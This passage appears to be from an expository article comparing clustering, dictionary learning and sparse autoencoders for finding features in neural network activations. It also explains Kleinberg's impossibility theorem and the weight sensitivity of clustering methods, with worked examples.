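# How the choice of unsupervised method shapes the features found in neural networks

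## What do clustering, dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders do with a model's activations?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network works by examining its internal parts. Each time a language model processes a token (a word or a fragment of one), every layer produces a list of numbers, typically thousands of them, called the layer's activation vector for that token. Researchers want to describe these vectors in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the network appears to represent, such as being in French or mentioning a bridge. Nobody has a list of these features in advance, so researchers use unsupervised methods, which work from the activation vectors alone, without labels.

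Clustering sorts a model's activation vectors into groups. Dictionary learning rebuilds each vector as a sum of a few pieces from a shared set, and a sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained to do the same in a single quick step. These methods can find different features in the same activations, which raises the question of how much the features come from the network and how much from the method.

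### Neurons and directions

A neuron is a single coordinate of the activation vector in a layer that applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. It is the obvious unit for analyzing activations, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) points out that such a function makes the coordinates special and gives training some incentive to align features with them. However, many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of one neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names.

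Elhage and colleagues propose superposition as the explanation. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. To observe superposition, they trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in a pentagon.

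The price is interference. Suppose an activation vector x is the sum of unit-length feature directions dⱼ, each multiplied by its strength zⱼ. Reading off feature i by projecting x onto dᵢ gives

dᵢ · x = zᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (dᵢ · dⱼ) zⱼ

The first term is the strength of the feature we want to measure, and the sum is crosstalk from every other active feature. If few features are active together, most terms of the sum are zero, so the crosstalk stays small.

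These methods rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) writes this as f(x) = Az(x), where the columns of A are the directions and z(x) lists their strengths, which are non-negative and mostly zero. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) finds that the number of features a layer can hold grows exponentially with its number of neurons, even if later layers can read them only by linear operations.

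The linear representation hypothesis is less settled than its wide use suggests, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes it as a family of hypotheses. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version, that all features are linear, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the circle in which the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week. The weak version is very hard to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the linear features. Results can also depend on how researchers define a feature. In a model that had learned the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black stones from white with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. Accuracy reached 99 per cent when the classifiers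 instead distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's.

Recent work has also weakened the case against neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits, which are small sets of units that suffice to reproduce a behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons reproduced subject-verb agreement almost perfectly, a circuit as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features. Much of the gap in earlier comparisons arose because they used the output of the network's neuron layers, where the neurons' values are already mixed together. This made circuits about a hundred times larger.

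Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found more mixed results when they compared neurons with transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that imitate what a layer does to its input. Neurons were about as interpretable as the learned features at their strongest activations, but polysemantic over their wider range. There were also almost no neurons for narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers took the best-matching unit and checked whether it fired on the phrase in the text that activated it most. Transcoder features passed for 75.6 per cent of the phrases and neurons for almost none. Some apparent polysemanticity may come from how neurons are described. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports that Cammarata (2026) attributes much of it to generalization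 across related patterns. Neurons are therefore usable for some purposes but poorly suited to cataloguing fine-grained concepts.

### Three objectives in one notation

Clustering, dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders each approximate an activation vector x by a weighted sum Dz = z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ. The columns d₁, …, dₘ of the matrix D are vectors of the same dimension as x, and the code z lists their m coefficients, of which k are nonzero.

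K-means, the best-known clustering method, chooses m centroids so as to minimise

Σₓ minⱼ ‖x − dⱼ‖²

that is, the squared distance from each vector to its nearest centroid, summed over the data. The usual algorithm alternates two steps. It assigns every vector to the nearest centroid, then moves each centroid to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until nothing changes. The result for any input is a single group label.

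Directions in which the data vary a lot dominate the sum of squared distances that k-means minimizes. The monograph *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) applied k-means with 256 centroids to 400,000 small patches of photographs, where most of the energy lies in low frequencies. The centroids were mostly smooth, low-frequency patterns unless the data were first whitened, which means rescaled to give all directions equal variance. The objectives of dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders contain the same squared error.

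Sparse coding, the standard form of dictionary learning, calls the columns of D atoms and lets several of them add up. It minimises

Σₓ ( ‖x − Dz‖² + λ R(z) )

over the dictionary and over a separate code z for every x. In the version that Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, set out, the coefficients cannot be negative and no atom may be longer than 1. R(z) is a penalty on codes that use many atoms, and λ sets its price. Zhao explains why the penalty matters: if codes may use every atom, one can rotate the dictionary, rotate the codes to match and rebuild the data just as well, so the individual atoms need not mean anything. Sparsity rules out most of these rotations.

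The ideal penalty would count the active atoms (the L0 norm), but the gradient of a count is zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based training can't use it directly. The common substitute is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. It shrinks every active coefficient towards zero, even when this doesn't make the code sparser. For example, if a vector is exactly a times a single unit-length atom, minimising (a − z)² + λz over the coefficient z gives z = a − λ/2. With a = 2 and λ = 1, the code records a strength of 1.5 instead of 2.

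A sparse autoencoder (SAE) keeps the dictionary but drops the separate search for each code. An encoder computes the code in one pass, and a linear decoder rebuilds the vector:

z = σ(Wx + b),  x̂ = Dz + b′

Training adjusts W, D and the offsets b and b′ to reduce ‖x − x̂‖², usually with a sparsity penalty added. Each of the m units, or latents, pairs one row of the encoder with one atom. Hindupur and colleagues stress that the shortcut limits an SAE to codes that one linear map followed by the activation function σ can produce, so it may miss the best sparse code.

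The shortcut also makes very large dictionaries practical. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65 per cent of the latents were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

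### What the activation functions do

The encoder's linear step produces m raw numbers, and the activation function σ determines which of them are set to zero. The example below compares the common choices of σ on two made-up inputs with five latents each.

| Activation function | Operation | Raw numbers (2.0, 1.1, 0.9, 0.2, −0.5) | Raw numbers (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | sets negative numbers to 0 | (2.0, 1.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0) |
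| TopK, with k = 2 | keeps the k largest, sets the rest to 0 | (2.0, 1.1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0.3, 0, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU, with threshold 0.5 | sets numbers below the threshold to 0, leaves the others unchanged | (2.0, 1.1, 0.9, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |

A ReLU SAE needs a penalty such as L1 to produce sparse codes, and so has the shrinkage that comes with it. A TopK SAE needs no such penalty because the TopK function fixes how many latents are active. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) therefore trained TopK SAEs on reconstruction error alone, including one with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations.

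JumpReLU addresses a different weakness of ReLU. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues explain in *Jumping Ahead* (2024) that the raw number for an absent feature is often small but still positive, and ReLU lets it through. Lowering the offset b removes these false positives, but it also subtracts the same amount from every genuine activation. JumpReLU uses a threshold to decide whether a latent is on, separately from estimating how strongly. In their tests on Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU rebuilt activations at least as well as TopK at equal sparsity, and randomly chosen latents of both kinds were about equally interpretable. Hindupur and colleagues argue that the activation functions nonetheless rest on different assumptions about what a feature looks like.

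### K-means as the one-atom case

*Efficient Dictionary Learning via Very Sparse Random Projections* (2015) notes that k-means is a special case of dictionary learning in which each data point may use only one atom, with a coefficient of 1. If the code z has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, then Dz is dⱼ, and the error ‖x − Dz‖² becomes ‖x − dⱼ‖². The best such code therefore selects the nearest centroid, which gives the k-means objective. The sparsity penalty is the same for every such code, so it doesn't affect the choice. The k in "k-means" refers to the number of centroids, which is m here, while k here is the number of active atoms, which is 1.

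These restrictions can be loosened one at a time. *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2014) first lets the coefficient vary but requires atoms to have length 1. Each atom then represents a direction instead of a location. For example, the points (1,1) and (3,3) can share one atom with different coefficients, whereas k-means would need two centroids to match both exactly. Allowing more than one active atom is the larger change, because a point can then be represented by a combination of atoms.

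Good reconstruction does not guarantee informative features with any of these methods. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by spreading its latents densely through the space, yet reveal no structure in the activations.

### Three points, several descriptions

Suppose a layer has only two dimensions. The first coordinate is 1 if a text is about music, the second is 1 if it is in French, and each is 0 otherwise. The data consist of the points (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) in equal numbers.

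K-means with three centroids puts one on each point, so its error is zero. It finds three groups, one of which contains texts that are both French and about music.

A dictionary with two atoms, both of which can be active at once, also achieves zero error. Its atoms are the axes (1,0) and (0,1), "music" and "French", and it rebuilds (1,1) as their sum, without a separate atom for "both". This solution depends on a ban on negative coefficients, which excludes the alternative atoms (1,0) and (1,1). If coefficients could be negative, that second dictionary could rebuild "French" as "French music" minus "music", and it would do equally well by a count of active atoms, since each dictionary uses four across the three points.

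Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most around their mean, then the next such direction at right angles to the first. Here the first is (1,−1), which accounts for three quarters of the variance, and the second is (1,1). PCA therefore describes a text first by how much more music than French it contains, and then by how much it contains of the two combined. If the analyst skips the usual step of subtracting the mean, the order reverses. Elhage and colleagues have the intuition that "cat" and "car" are features, while cat+car and cat−car "seem like mixtures of features". That intuition favors the dictionary's directions over PCA's, but nothing about the three points requires this choice.

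With two centroids, k-means has to group (1,1) with either (1,0) or (0,1). Both groupings give a total squared error of 1/2, so the starting positions of the centroids determine whether k-means groups French music with music or with French.

Three centroids, two dictionary atoms and two principal components each reconstruct the data perfectly, so reconstruction error can't be used to decide which description is right. It doesn't show whether this layer has a feature for French music or only one for music and one for French, or whether the answer depends entirely on the choice of method.

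### Inductive bias, granularity and balance

A method's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one answer over others that fit the data equally well. The term comes from the study of learning from examples, where Mitchell (1980) defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than consistency with the data. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and DesJardins, 1995) quotes this definition, treats bias as part of every type of learning, and divides it into two kinds. Representational bias determines which answers a method can express, and procedural bias determines the order in which the method searches through them. K-means cannot express "music plus French" because it allows only one active unit, which is a representational bias. The role of the starting positions in the two-centroid case is an example of procedural bias.

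Inductive bias affects the granularity of an inventory, which is how broad or narrow its units are. In the toy layer, adding a third atom in the direction of (1,1) lets every point use a single atom, so a sparsity penalty now favours a separate unit for French music. The number of available units matters in real SAEs too, where several narrower latents in a larger dictionary can replace a broad one in a small dictionary (feature splitting). Templeton and colleagues found a latent for monuments and popular tourist attractions in their smallest SAE and one for the Golden Gate Bridge in their largest.

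It also shows up in balance, meaning how evenly a method divides its units between common and rare, or large and small, groups in the data. In the k-means example with two centroids, the tie breaks if (1,0) occurs twice as often as each of the other points. Grouping (1,1) with the common point (1,0) gives a total squared error of 2/3 and splits the four observations three to one. Grouping it with the rare point (0,1) gives an error of 1/2 and splits them two and two. K-means therefore groups French music with French, although only the frequency of one point has changed.

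## Why can no clustering method satisfy three simple requirements at once?

K-means groups French music with French because of the quantity it minimises, and there is a limit to how far any clustering method can avoid such preferences. Kleinberg's *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (2002) sets out three properties that seem reasonable to ask of any clustering method and proves that no method has all three. The proof depends on how finely a method divides the data.

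### The three requirements

In the theorem, a clustering function f takes a set of two or more points, with a distance d between every pair, and returns a partition, which puts each point in exactly one cluster. Distances must be symmetric, and positive between different points. They are the only input, so f receives no coordinates or target number of clusters.

Scale-invariance requires that f(αd) = f(d) for every positive number α. Someone who measures in miles should get the same groups as someone who measures in kilometres.

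Richness requires that f can return any partition of the points, given suitable distances.

Consistency requires f to return the same partition when the evidence for it gets stronger. Shortening any distances within the partition's clusters, or lengthening any distances between them, must not change the result.

With only two points, scale-invariance and richness already conflict. Rescaling can turn the one distance between them into any other, so a scale-invariant method must always join the two points or always separate them, which violates richness. With three or more points, a method can have any two of the properties, but not all three.

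### The proof with three points

Kleinberg derives the theorem from a stronger result about scale-invariance and consistency alone. The possible outputs of a method with both properties always form an antichain, a collection of partitions in which none refines another. One partition refines another if each of its clusters lies inside a cluster of the other, as when it splits the other's "music" cluster into "jazz" and "opera".

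Suppose such a method returns the single cluster {A, B, C} when three texts A, B and C are all 1 apart, and the refinement {A, B}, {C} when A and B are 1 apart and C is 5 from each of them. A contradiction follows in four steps.

1. By consistency, the method returns the single cluster whenever all three distances are at most 1. It returns {A, B}, {C} whenever A and B are at most 1 apart and C is at least 5 from both.
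2. Put A and B 0.1 apart, with C at distance 1 from both. No distance exceeds 1, so the method returns the single cluster.
3. Multiply these distances by 5. A and B are now 0.5 apart and C is 5 from both, so the method returns {A, B}, {C}.
4. By scale-invariance, multiplying by 5 can't change the answer, yet it has.

The particular numbers don't matter. Let F be any partition that refines a different partition G, and suppose the method can return both. Consistency guarantees thresholds a₀ < b₀ such that the method returns F whenever distances within F's clusters are at most a₀ and distances between them are at least b₀. The same holds for G with some thresholds a₁ < b₁.

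Now set distances within F's clusters to a tiny number ε, all other distances within G's clusters to a₁, and distances between G's clusters to b₁. The method returns G. Multiplying every distance by b₀/a₁ makes the distances between F's clusters at least b₀. Distances within F's clusters become εb₀/a₁, which is below a₀ if ε is small enough. So the method must return F, although only the scale has changed.

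The impossibility theorem follows directly. The partition that puts every point in its own cluster refines all the others, so the set of all partitions is not an antichain, and no scale-invariant and consistent method can return every partition. Kleinberg notes that almost the same proof works if the method only has to handle Euclidean distances.

### The consequence for granularity

A scale-invariant and consistent method can therefore never return a coarse partition for some distances and a refinement of it for others. Three points have five partitions, but under this antichain condition the number of clusters cannot depend on the distances. The method must always return one cluster, always return two clusters, or always return three single points.

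Fixing the number of clusters produces an antichain, but an antichain can also contain partitions with different numbers of clusters. With four points, neither {A, B}, {C, D} nor {A}, {C}, {B, D} refines the other, so a single method can return both, for different distances. Kleinberg proves that any antichain can be the set of partitions returned by a scale-invariant and consistent method. For any given distances, the method returns the member of the antichain with the smallest total of within-cluster distances. Rescaling multiplies every member's total by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the choice. The method is consistent because all the distances that shrink lie inside the chosen partition's clusters. Its total therefore falls by the full amount of the shrinkage, and no other member's total can fall by more.

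The restriction to an antichain is essential because, if all partitions were allowed, the method would always put each point in its own cluster, which gives a total of zero.

### Three ways to stop single-linkage

Kleinberg uses single-linkage clustering to show that any two of the requirements are compatible. This method starts with every point on its own and links pairs of points, closest first. Points connected by a chain of links form a cluster. The method needs a rule for when to stop, because otherwise it would join all the points into one cluster.

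The table applies three such rules to points on a line. All three give the same clusters for the points in the first column of results. The remaining columns rescale those points from yards to feet, move the last point further away, and replace the points with two well-separated pairs.

| Stopping rule | 0, 1, 4, 10 | Rescaled: 0, 3, 12, 30 | Last point moved: 0, 1, 4, 20 | Two pairs: 0, 1, 10, 12 | Requirement given up |
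|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at 3 clusters | {0, 1} {4} {10} | {0, 3} {12} {30} | {0, 1} {4} {20} | {0, 1} {10} {12} | Richness |
| Link distances up to 2.5 | {0, 1} {4} {10} | {0} {3} {12} {30} | {0, 1} {4} {20} | {0, 1} {10, 12} | Scale-invariance |
| Link distances up to ¼ of the largest | {0, 1} {4} {10} | {0, 3} {12} {30} | {0, 1, 4} {20} | {0, 1} {10, 12} | Consistency |

With a fixed number of clusters, the method can't return a partition into two, so it splits one of the two pairs. With a fixed distance, the result depends on the unit of measurement. With a relative distance, a single remote point can change how the method groups all the others. For example, moving the last point from 10 to 20 doubles the largest distance, so 4 now counts as close to 1. That move only lengthened distances between clusters, so a consistent method would have returned the same clusters.

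### Why k-means fails

K-means fails richness because the user fixes the number of clusters. It also fails consistency, which Kleinberg proves for a version whose centres must be data points. The proof covers a family of methods, including k-median, which adds up distances to the nearest centre instead of squared distances.

The argument uses a group X of 100 points, each 1 from the others, and a group Y of 10 points, each 0.1 from the others. Every point of X is 1.1 from every point of Y. With two centres, placing one in each group gives a total squared distance to the nearest centre of 99.09, while placing both in X gives 110.1, so the clusters are X and Y.

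We now divide X into two halves and shorten the distances within each half to 0.1, leaving all other distances unchanged. The sum of squared distances to the nearest centre is 13.08 with one centre in each half of X, against 50.58 with one centre in X and one in Y. K-means therefore splits X and assigns the points of Y to the two halves, although we only moved points in the same cluster closer together.

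*On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (Kłopotek and Kłopotek, 2018) shows that k-means also fails in ordinary Euclidean space, where the centres are averages. Of the three requirements, k-means fully satisfies only scale-invariance. It meets half of the consistency requirement, because lengthening distances between clusters leaves the best solution unchanged, but shortening distances within clusters can change it.

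### Is consistency too much to ask?

The example of X and Y can equally be used as an argument against consistency. After the change, X consists of two tight groups with a wide gap between them, and an observer who saw only the new distances would be unlikely to call it one cluster. Consistency allows distances within a cluster to shrink unevenly, which can create new structure inside it, yet requires the clustering to stay the same. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) makes this criticism, the most common one in the literature.

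*Measures of Clustering Quality* (Ackerman and Ben-David, 2008) attributes the problem to consistency, which requires more than its intuitive meaning suggests. Shrinking distances within clusters and increasing distances between them plausibly should not make a partition worse. But a clustering function returns only the best partition, so consistency also requires that no other partition become better than it after the change. In the paper's counterexample, the data starts with a good partition into six clusters. A permitted change makes three larger groups more distinct, and partitioning the data into those three is then better than keeping the original six.

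They therefore restate the requirements for quality measures, which score a given partition instead of choosing one. Rescaling must not change the score, a consistent change must not make it worse, and every non-trivial partition must get the best score under some set of distances. These requirements are compatible. One measure that meets all three picks a centre for each cluster and divides each point's distance to its own centre by its distance to the nearest other centre. A point 1 from its own centre and 9 from the nearest other centre scores 1/9. The measure averages these ratios, using the centres that make the average smallest, and a lower average is better. A consistent change can only shorten the distances in the numerators and lengthen those in the denominators, so it can never make the score worse.

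This removes the contradiction for judging partitions, but it remains for choosing them, because picking the best-scoring partition turns the measure back into a clustering function. With four or more points, some non-trivial partitions refine others, so the antichain result applies and the function must violate consistency. Ackerman and Ben-David would not regard this as a defect, since on their view the new best-scoring partition may be the better choice.

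Kleinberg had already considered weaker forms of consistency. If a consistent change may split clusters but not merge them, the theorem still holds, but a method can meet all the other demands and return every partition except the one that puts each point in its own cluster. If the change may either split or merge clusters, a method can satisfy all three requirements.

Kłopotek and Kłopotek report proofs by Ackerman and colleagues that either half of consistency alone still conflicts with scale-invariance and richness. Suppose a method puts all the points in a single cluster for one set of distances. Any other set of distances can be rescaled until all of them are smaller than the smallest original distance. Moving from the original distances to these only shrinks distances within the cluster, so the method must again return a single cluster. By scale-invariance, it must do the same for the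 distances before rescaling, so it can never return anything else, which violates richness. The same argument, with stretching instead of shrinking, applies to a method that once leaves every point on its own.

Kłopotek and Kłopotek point out that in a space with a fixed number of dimensions, contracting one cluster generally brings some of its points closer to other clusters, so many of the changes that consistency describes are impossible. They instead propose centric consistency, which covers only changes that move a cluster's points towards its centre. K-means satisfies it. This result is useful for understanding k-means, but the requirement refers to centres, so it already assumes something about what a cluster looks like.

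### Fixing the number of clusters

Users often tell the method how many clusters to find. Two different partitions into the same number of clusters never refine one another, so the theorem's obstacle disappears. *A Uniqueness Theorem for Clustering* (Bosagh Zadeh and Ben-David, 2009) makes this number an input and replaces richness with the requirement that every partition into that many clusters be possible. Single-linkage then has all three properties, as does min-sum clustering, which minimises the sum of within-cluster distances. K-means still doesn't have all three, because the example of X and Y used two clusters throughout.

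Bosagh Zadeh and Ben-David prove that single-linkage is the only method that satisfies consistency, the adapted richness and two further axioms. The first, order-consistency, requires the clusters to depend only on the ranking of the distances, not their sizes. The second requires the method to return the same clusters for any two sets of distances that have the same minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the points.

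The proof starts from distances for which the unknown method returns the same partition as single-linkage does on the target data. Such distances exist because of the adapted richness axiom. The proof then changes them step by step into the target distances without changing the output. Consistency permits shortening distances within clusters and lengthening those between them. The tree axiom permits lengthening any within-cluster distance that the tree doesn't use, and order-consistency permits adjusting the exact lengths at the end.

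Min-sum clustering fails both added axioms. Suppose the points form two large, tight groups, except that two points in one group are far apart. Min-sum keeps those two points together at first, because separating them would increase the sum of distances within clusters. But if they move far enough apart, it puts them in different clusters. Single-linkage still keeps them together, because a chain of short links connects them.

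Whether that is right depends on the data. Bosagh Zadeh and Ben-David recommend single-linkage for items such as DNA sequences or repeatedly copied folk tales, where a chain of small changes can point to a common ancestor. They do not expect every clustering method to satisfy the tree axiom. Their theorem therefore identifies the method that suits one idea of a cluster, and the user still has to choose the number of clusters.

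### Letting the data set the number

*Clustering Redemption* (Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn, 2018) proposes choosing the number of clusters from the data as well. The first step is to find the natural number of clusters, and the second is to find the best partition into that many. The first step uses a version of the elbow method, which looks for the point at which adding a cluster helps most. If OPTₖ is the lowest value of the clustering objective achievable with k clusters, the rule picks the k that maximises OPTₖ₋₁/OPTₖ, excluding the trivial cases of one cluster and one cluster per point. Under the paper's amended consistency requirement, a consistent change must leave the partition the same only if it leaves the natural number of clusters the same.

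For single-linkage, the rule uses the total length of the links. With points at 0, 1, 4 and 10, this total is 10 for one cluster, 4 for two and 1 for three. The ratios are 2.5 for two clusters and 4 for three, so the rule picks three. When the last point moves to 20, the total for one cluster rises to 20 and the ratio for two clusters rises to 5, so the rule picks two. The amended axiom allows the partition to change because the natural number of clusters has changed. Single-linkage always satisfies the amended axiom because it is consistent for any fixed number of clusters.

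K-means can fail even the amended requirement. Cohen-Addad and colleagues prove that it meets the requirement when every point is more than 5.3 times as far from any other centre as from its own, and no cluster is more than one and a half times the size of another. They think this result partly explains why k-means works well in practice. The condition on cluster size also suggests that the behaviour of k-means depends on how many points each group has.

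### Returning a tree instead of a partition

A method can also avoid choosing a level of granularity by returning several. A hierarchical clustering is a tree of nested clusters, with single points at the bottom and the whole data set at the top. In the three-text proof, the tree can contain both {A, B} and {A, B, C}, so the two demands no longer conflict.

Carlsson and Mémoli (2010), in *Characterization, Stability and Convergence of Hierarchical Clustering Methods*, studied trees that record the height at which any two points first share a cluster. They set three conditions:

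- Two points on their own merge at a height equal to their distance.
- No two points merge at a height below the smallest distance in the data.
- If one data set can be mapped into another without lengthening any distance, no pair may merge at a greater height in the second tree than in the first.

Single-linkage is the only method that meets these conditions, so they obtain a uniqueness theorem where Kleinberg has an impossibility.

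The comparison is loose. Carlsson and Mémoli stress that their trees contain information about distances, which a partition lacks. Arias-Castro and Coda (2024), in *An Axiomatic Definition of Hierarchical Clustering*, call the connection to Kleinberg's theorem "somewhat unclear to us" because the two sets of axioms don't match closely.

Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) offer a more direct comparison in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*. They use trees without heights and translate Kleinberg's requirements almost word for word. For every partition, some set of distances must produce a tree that contains it, and a partition in the tree must remain after any change to the distances that strengthens it. They also require that the result not depend on how the points are labelled. Infinitely many methods meet these requirements, including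 single-linkage if it merges tied pairs simultaneously. The other standard linkage methods they examine do not, such as average linkage, which merges clusters according to the mean distance between their points, and complete linkage, which uses the largest distance.

These admissible methods can disagree about which clusters exist, and no single method finds all the clusters that the others find. But each method must report any group whose separation exceeds some threshold, where separation compares the smallest distance from the group to any outside point with the largest distance inside the group. Any finite collection of admissible methods therefore agrees on all groups that are separated well enough. The threshold varies between methods and has no upper limit across all of them, so the axioms alone never guarantee that a particular group will appear.

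Single-linkage repeatedly does well in these theorems, but it isn't popular. Carlsson and Mémoli describe its main weakness, chaining. It gives the same tree for a long line of points spaced 1 apart as for a compact group in which every point is 1 from every other. Practitioners usually prefer average or complete linkage, which favour compact groups, but with these methods tiny changes in the distances can produce very different trees. If three points lie at 0, 1 and 2, complete linkage that merges ties simultaneously joins them all at height 1. Moving the last point outwards even slightly raises the final merge to a height above 2.

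Trees also mostly postpone the choice of granularity. A user who needs a single partition must still choose where to cut the tree. Kuroda and colleagues point out that Kleinberg's theorem still applies at that step, so no rule for cutting the tree yields a method with all three of the original properties.

### Can the data alone decide the granularity?

Kleinberg presents the theorem as a way to distinguish clustering methods by their trade-offs. Others have read it as proof that clustering cannot be defined, but Ackerman and Ben-David reject this interpretation. What the theorem implies about neutrality depends on how we define a neutral method.

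The theorem does not rule out a neutral method if "neutral" means only that the method excludes no partition in advance. This property is richness, and two of the three stopping rules for single-linkage satisfy it. But richness is a weak guarantee, because it requires only that some distances, however contrived, lead to each partition. A method can satisfy it and still be strongly biased toward certain partitions on real data.

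The theorem implies that a method that is both scale-invariant and consistent can't let the data alone determine how fine the clusters are, because its possible outputs can't include both a partition and a refinement of it. Most researchers would rather keep scale-invariance, since units of measurement are arbitrary. There are good arguments against requiring consistency, and dropping it allows a method to adapt the fineness of its clusters to the data.

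Such a method still needs a rule for deciding when a gap is wide enough to separate two clusters, and reasonable rules give different answers. For the earlier points 0, 1, 4 and 10, the elbow method returns three clusters, {0, 1}, {4} and {10}. Single-linkage with a threshold of one third of the largest distance returns two, {0, 1, 4} and {10}. Both rules are scale-invariant and neither requires the user to choose the number of clusters, so the difference comes entirely from the rules.

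## Which clustering methods favour groups of equal size?

Kleinberg's requirements concern only the distances between points, but many clustering methods also respond to how often each point occurs. K-means, k-median and Ward's method tend to produce clusters of similar size, even if that means splitting a common group or merging rare ones. Single-linkage, complete-linkage and k-center do not. The difference matters for language models because a few very common tokens make up much of any text.

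### Three responses to frequency

In *Weighted Clustering*, Ackerman, Ben-David and colleagues (2016) give every point a positive weight, which can represent the number of times it occurs. They ask how many different partitions a method can return when the weights vary but the distances and the number of clusters stay fixed. They exclude the trivial cases of one cluster and one cluster per point.

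- A weight-robust method returns a single partition, whatever the weights, on every data set.
- A weight-sensitive method returns more than one partition on every data set.
- A weight-considering method ignores the weights on some data sets and responds to them on others.

| Response | Methods that return a partition | Methods that return a tree |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sensitive | k-means, k-median, k-medoids, min-sum | Ward's method, bisecting k-means |
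| Weight-considering | ratio cut | average-linkage |
| Weight-robust | k-center, min-diameter | single-linkage, complete-linkage |

K-medoids is k-means with data points as centres. Ward's method repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the k-means error. Bisecting k-means starts with all the data in one cluster and repeatedly splits clusters in two. K-center minimises the largest distance from any point to its centre, and min-diameter minimises the largest distance within a cluster. Ratio cut, an objective from spectral clustering, divides each cluster's total similarity to the rest of the data by the cluster's weight.

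K-means is weight-sensitive because putting two very frequent points in the same cluster produces a large error. Suppose any two points each have a large weight W. If they share a cluster, the centroid can't coincide with both, so the error grows in proportion to W. If they are in different clusters, each centroid can lie almost exactly on its heavy point, and the error stays below a fixed limit however large W becomes. Once W is large enough, K-means must therefore separate the two points. This means that its output on any data set will change if two points from the same cluster become frequent enough, however well separated the clusters are.

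### Two frequent points and a distant one

Suppose we want two clusters from points at 0 and 1, each of weight W, and a point at 10 of weight 1. Two clusterings could minimise the k-means error. One keeps the point at 10 separate, which puts the centroid of the other two points at 0.5 and gives an error of W/2. The other groups the points at 1 and 10, which gives an error of 81W/(W+1).

The two errors are equal when W is 161. K-means returns {0, 1} and {10} below that value, and {0} and {1, 10} above it. The switch happens because W/2 keeps growing with W, while 81W/(W+1) never exceeds 81. At W = 162, the centroid representing the point at 10 is at about 1.06.

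| Method | Error of {0, 1} {10} | Error of {0} {1, 10} | Keeps the distant point separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | W/2 | 81W/(W+1) | while W is below 161 |
| k-medoids, squared distances | W | 81 | while W is below 81 |
| k-median | W | 9 | while W is below 9 |
| k-center | 1 | 9 | always |

Ward's method compares the same two quantities as k-means when it chooses its first merge, so its result also changes at W = 161. Single-linkage always joins 0 and 1 first, because they are 1 apart and the next-closest pair is 9 apart. Moving the third point further away raises the threshold for k-means but does not remove it. If the point is a distance D from its nearest neighbour, the threshold is 2D² − 1, so a point at 91 stays separate until W reaches 16,199.

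Average-linkage never splits the frequent pair here either, but it does respond to weights on other data. Given points at 0, 4, 7 and 12, it first merges 4 and 7. With equal weights, the average distance from this pair is 5.5 to the point at 0 and 6.5 to the point at 12, so 0 joins next. If the point at 7 has nine times the weight of the point at 4, the averages become 6.7 and 5.3, and 12 joins instead. Ackerman and colleagues prove that average-linkage ignores weights exactly when the data has a tree in which, at every level, each point is closer to all members of its own cluster than to any point outside it. Ratio cut is certain to ignore weights only under a much stricter condition, that every similarity within a cluster exceeds every similarity between clusters and all the similarities between clusters are equal. Real data almost never satisfies this condition.

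The usual k-means algorithm does not always find the lowest error, so its result also depends on its starting points. If it starts from the two points furthest apart, 0 and 10, it returns {0, 1} and {10} for every W. But about half of all random starts pick one observation at 0 and one at 1. The point at 10 then joins the cluster containing 1, and for any W above 8 the algorithm stops there, although keeping 10 separate gives a lower error until W reaches 161. Ackerman and colleagues therefore classify the algorithm as weight-considering if it starts from distant points and weight-sensitive if it starts from random ones.

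### The uniform effect

The preference for equal sizes is visible in the k-means objective itself. With two clusters, minimising the squared error is the same as maximising

(n₁n₂/n) ‖c₁ − c₂‖²

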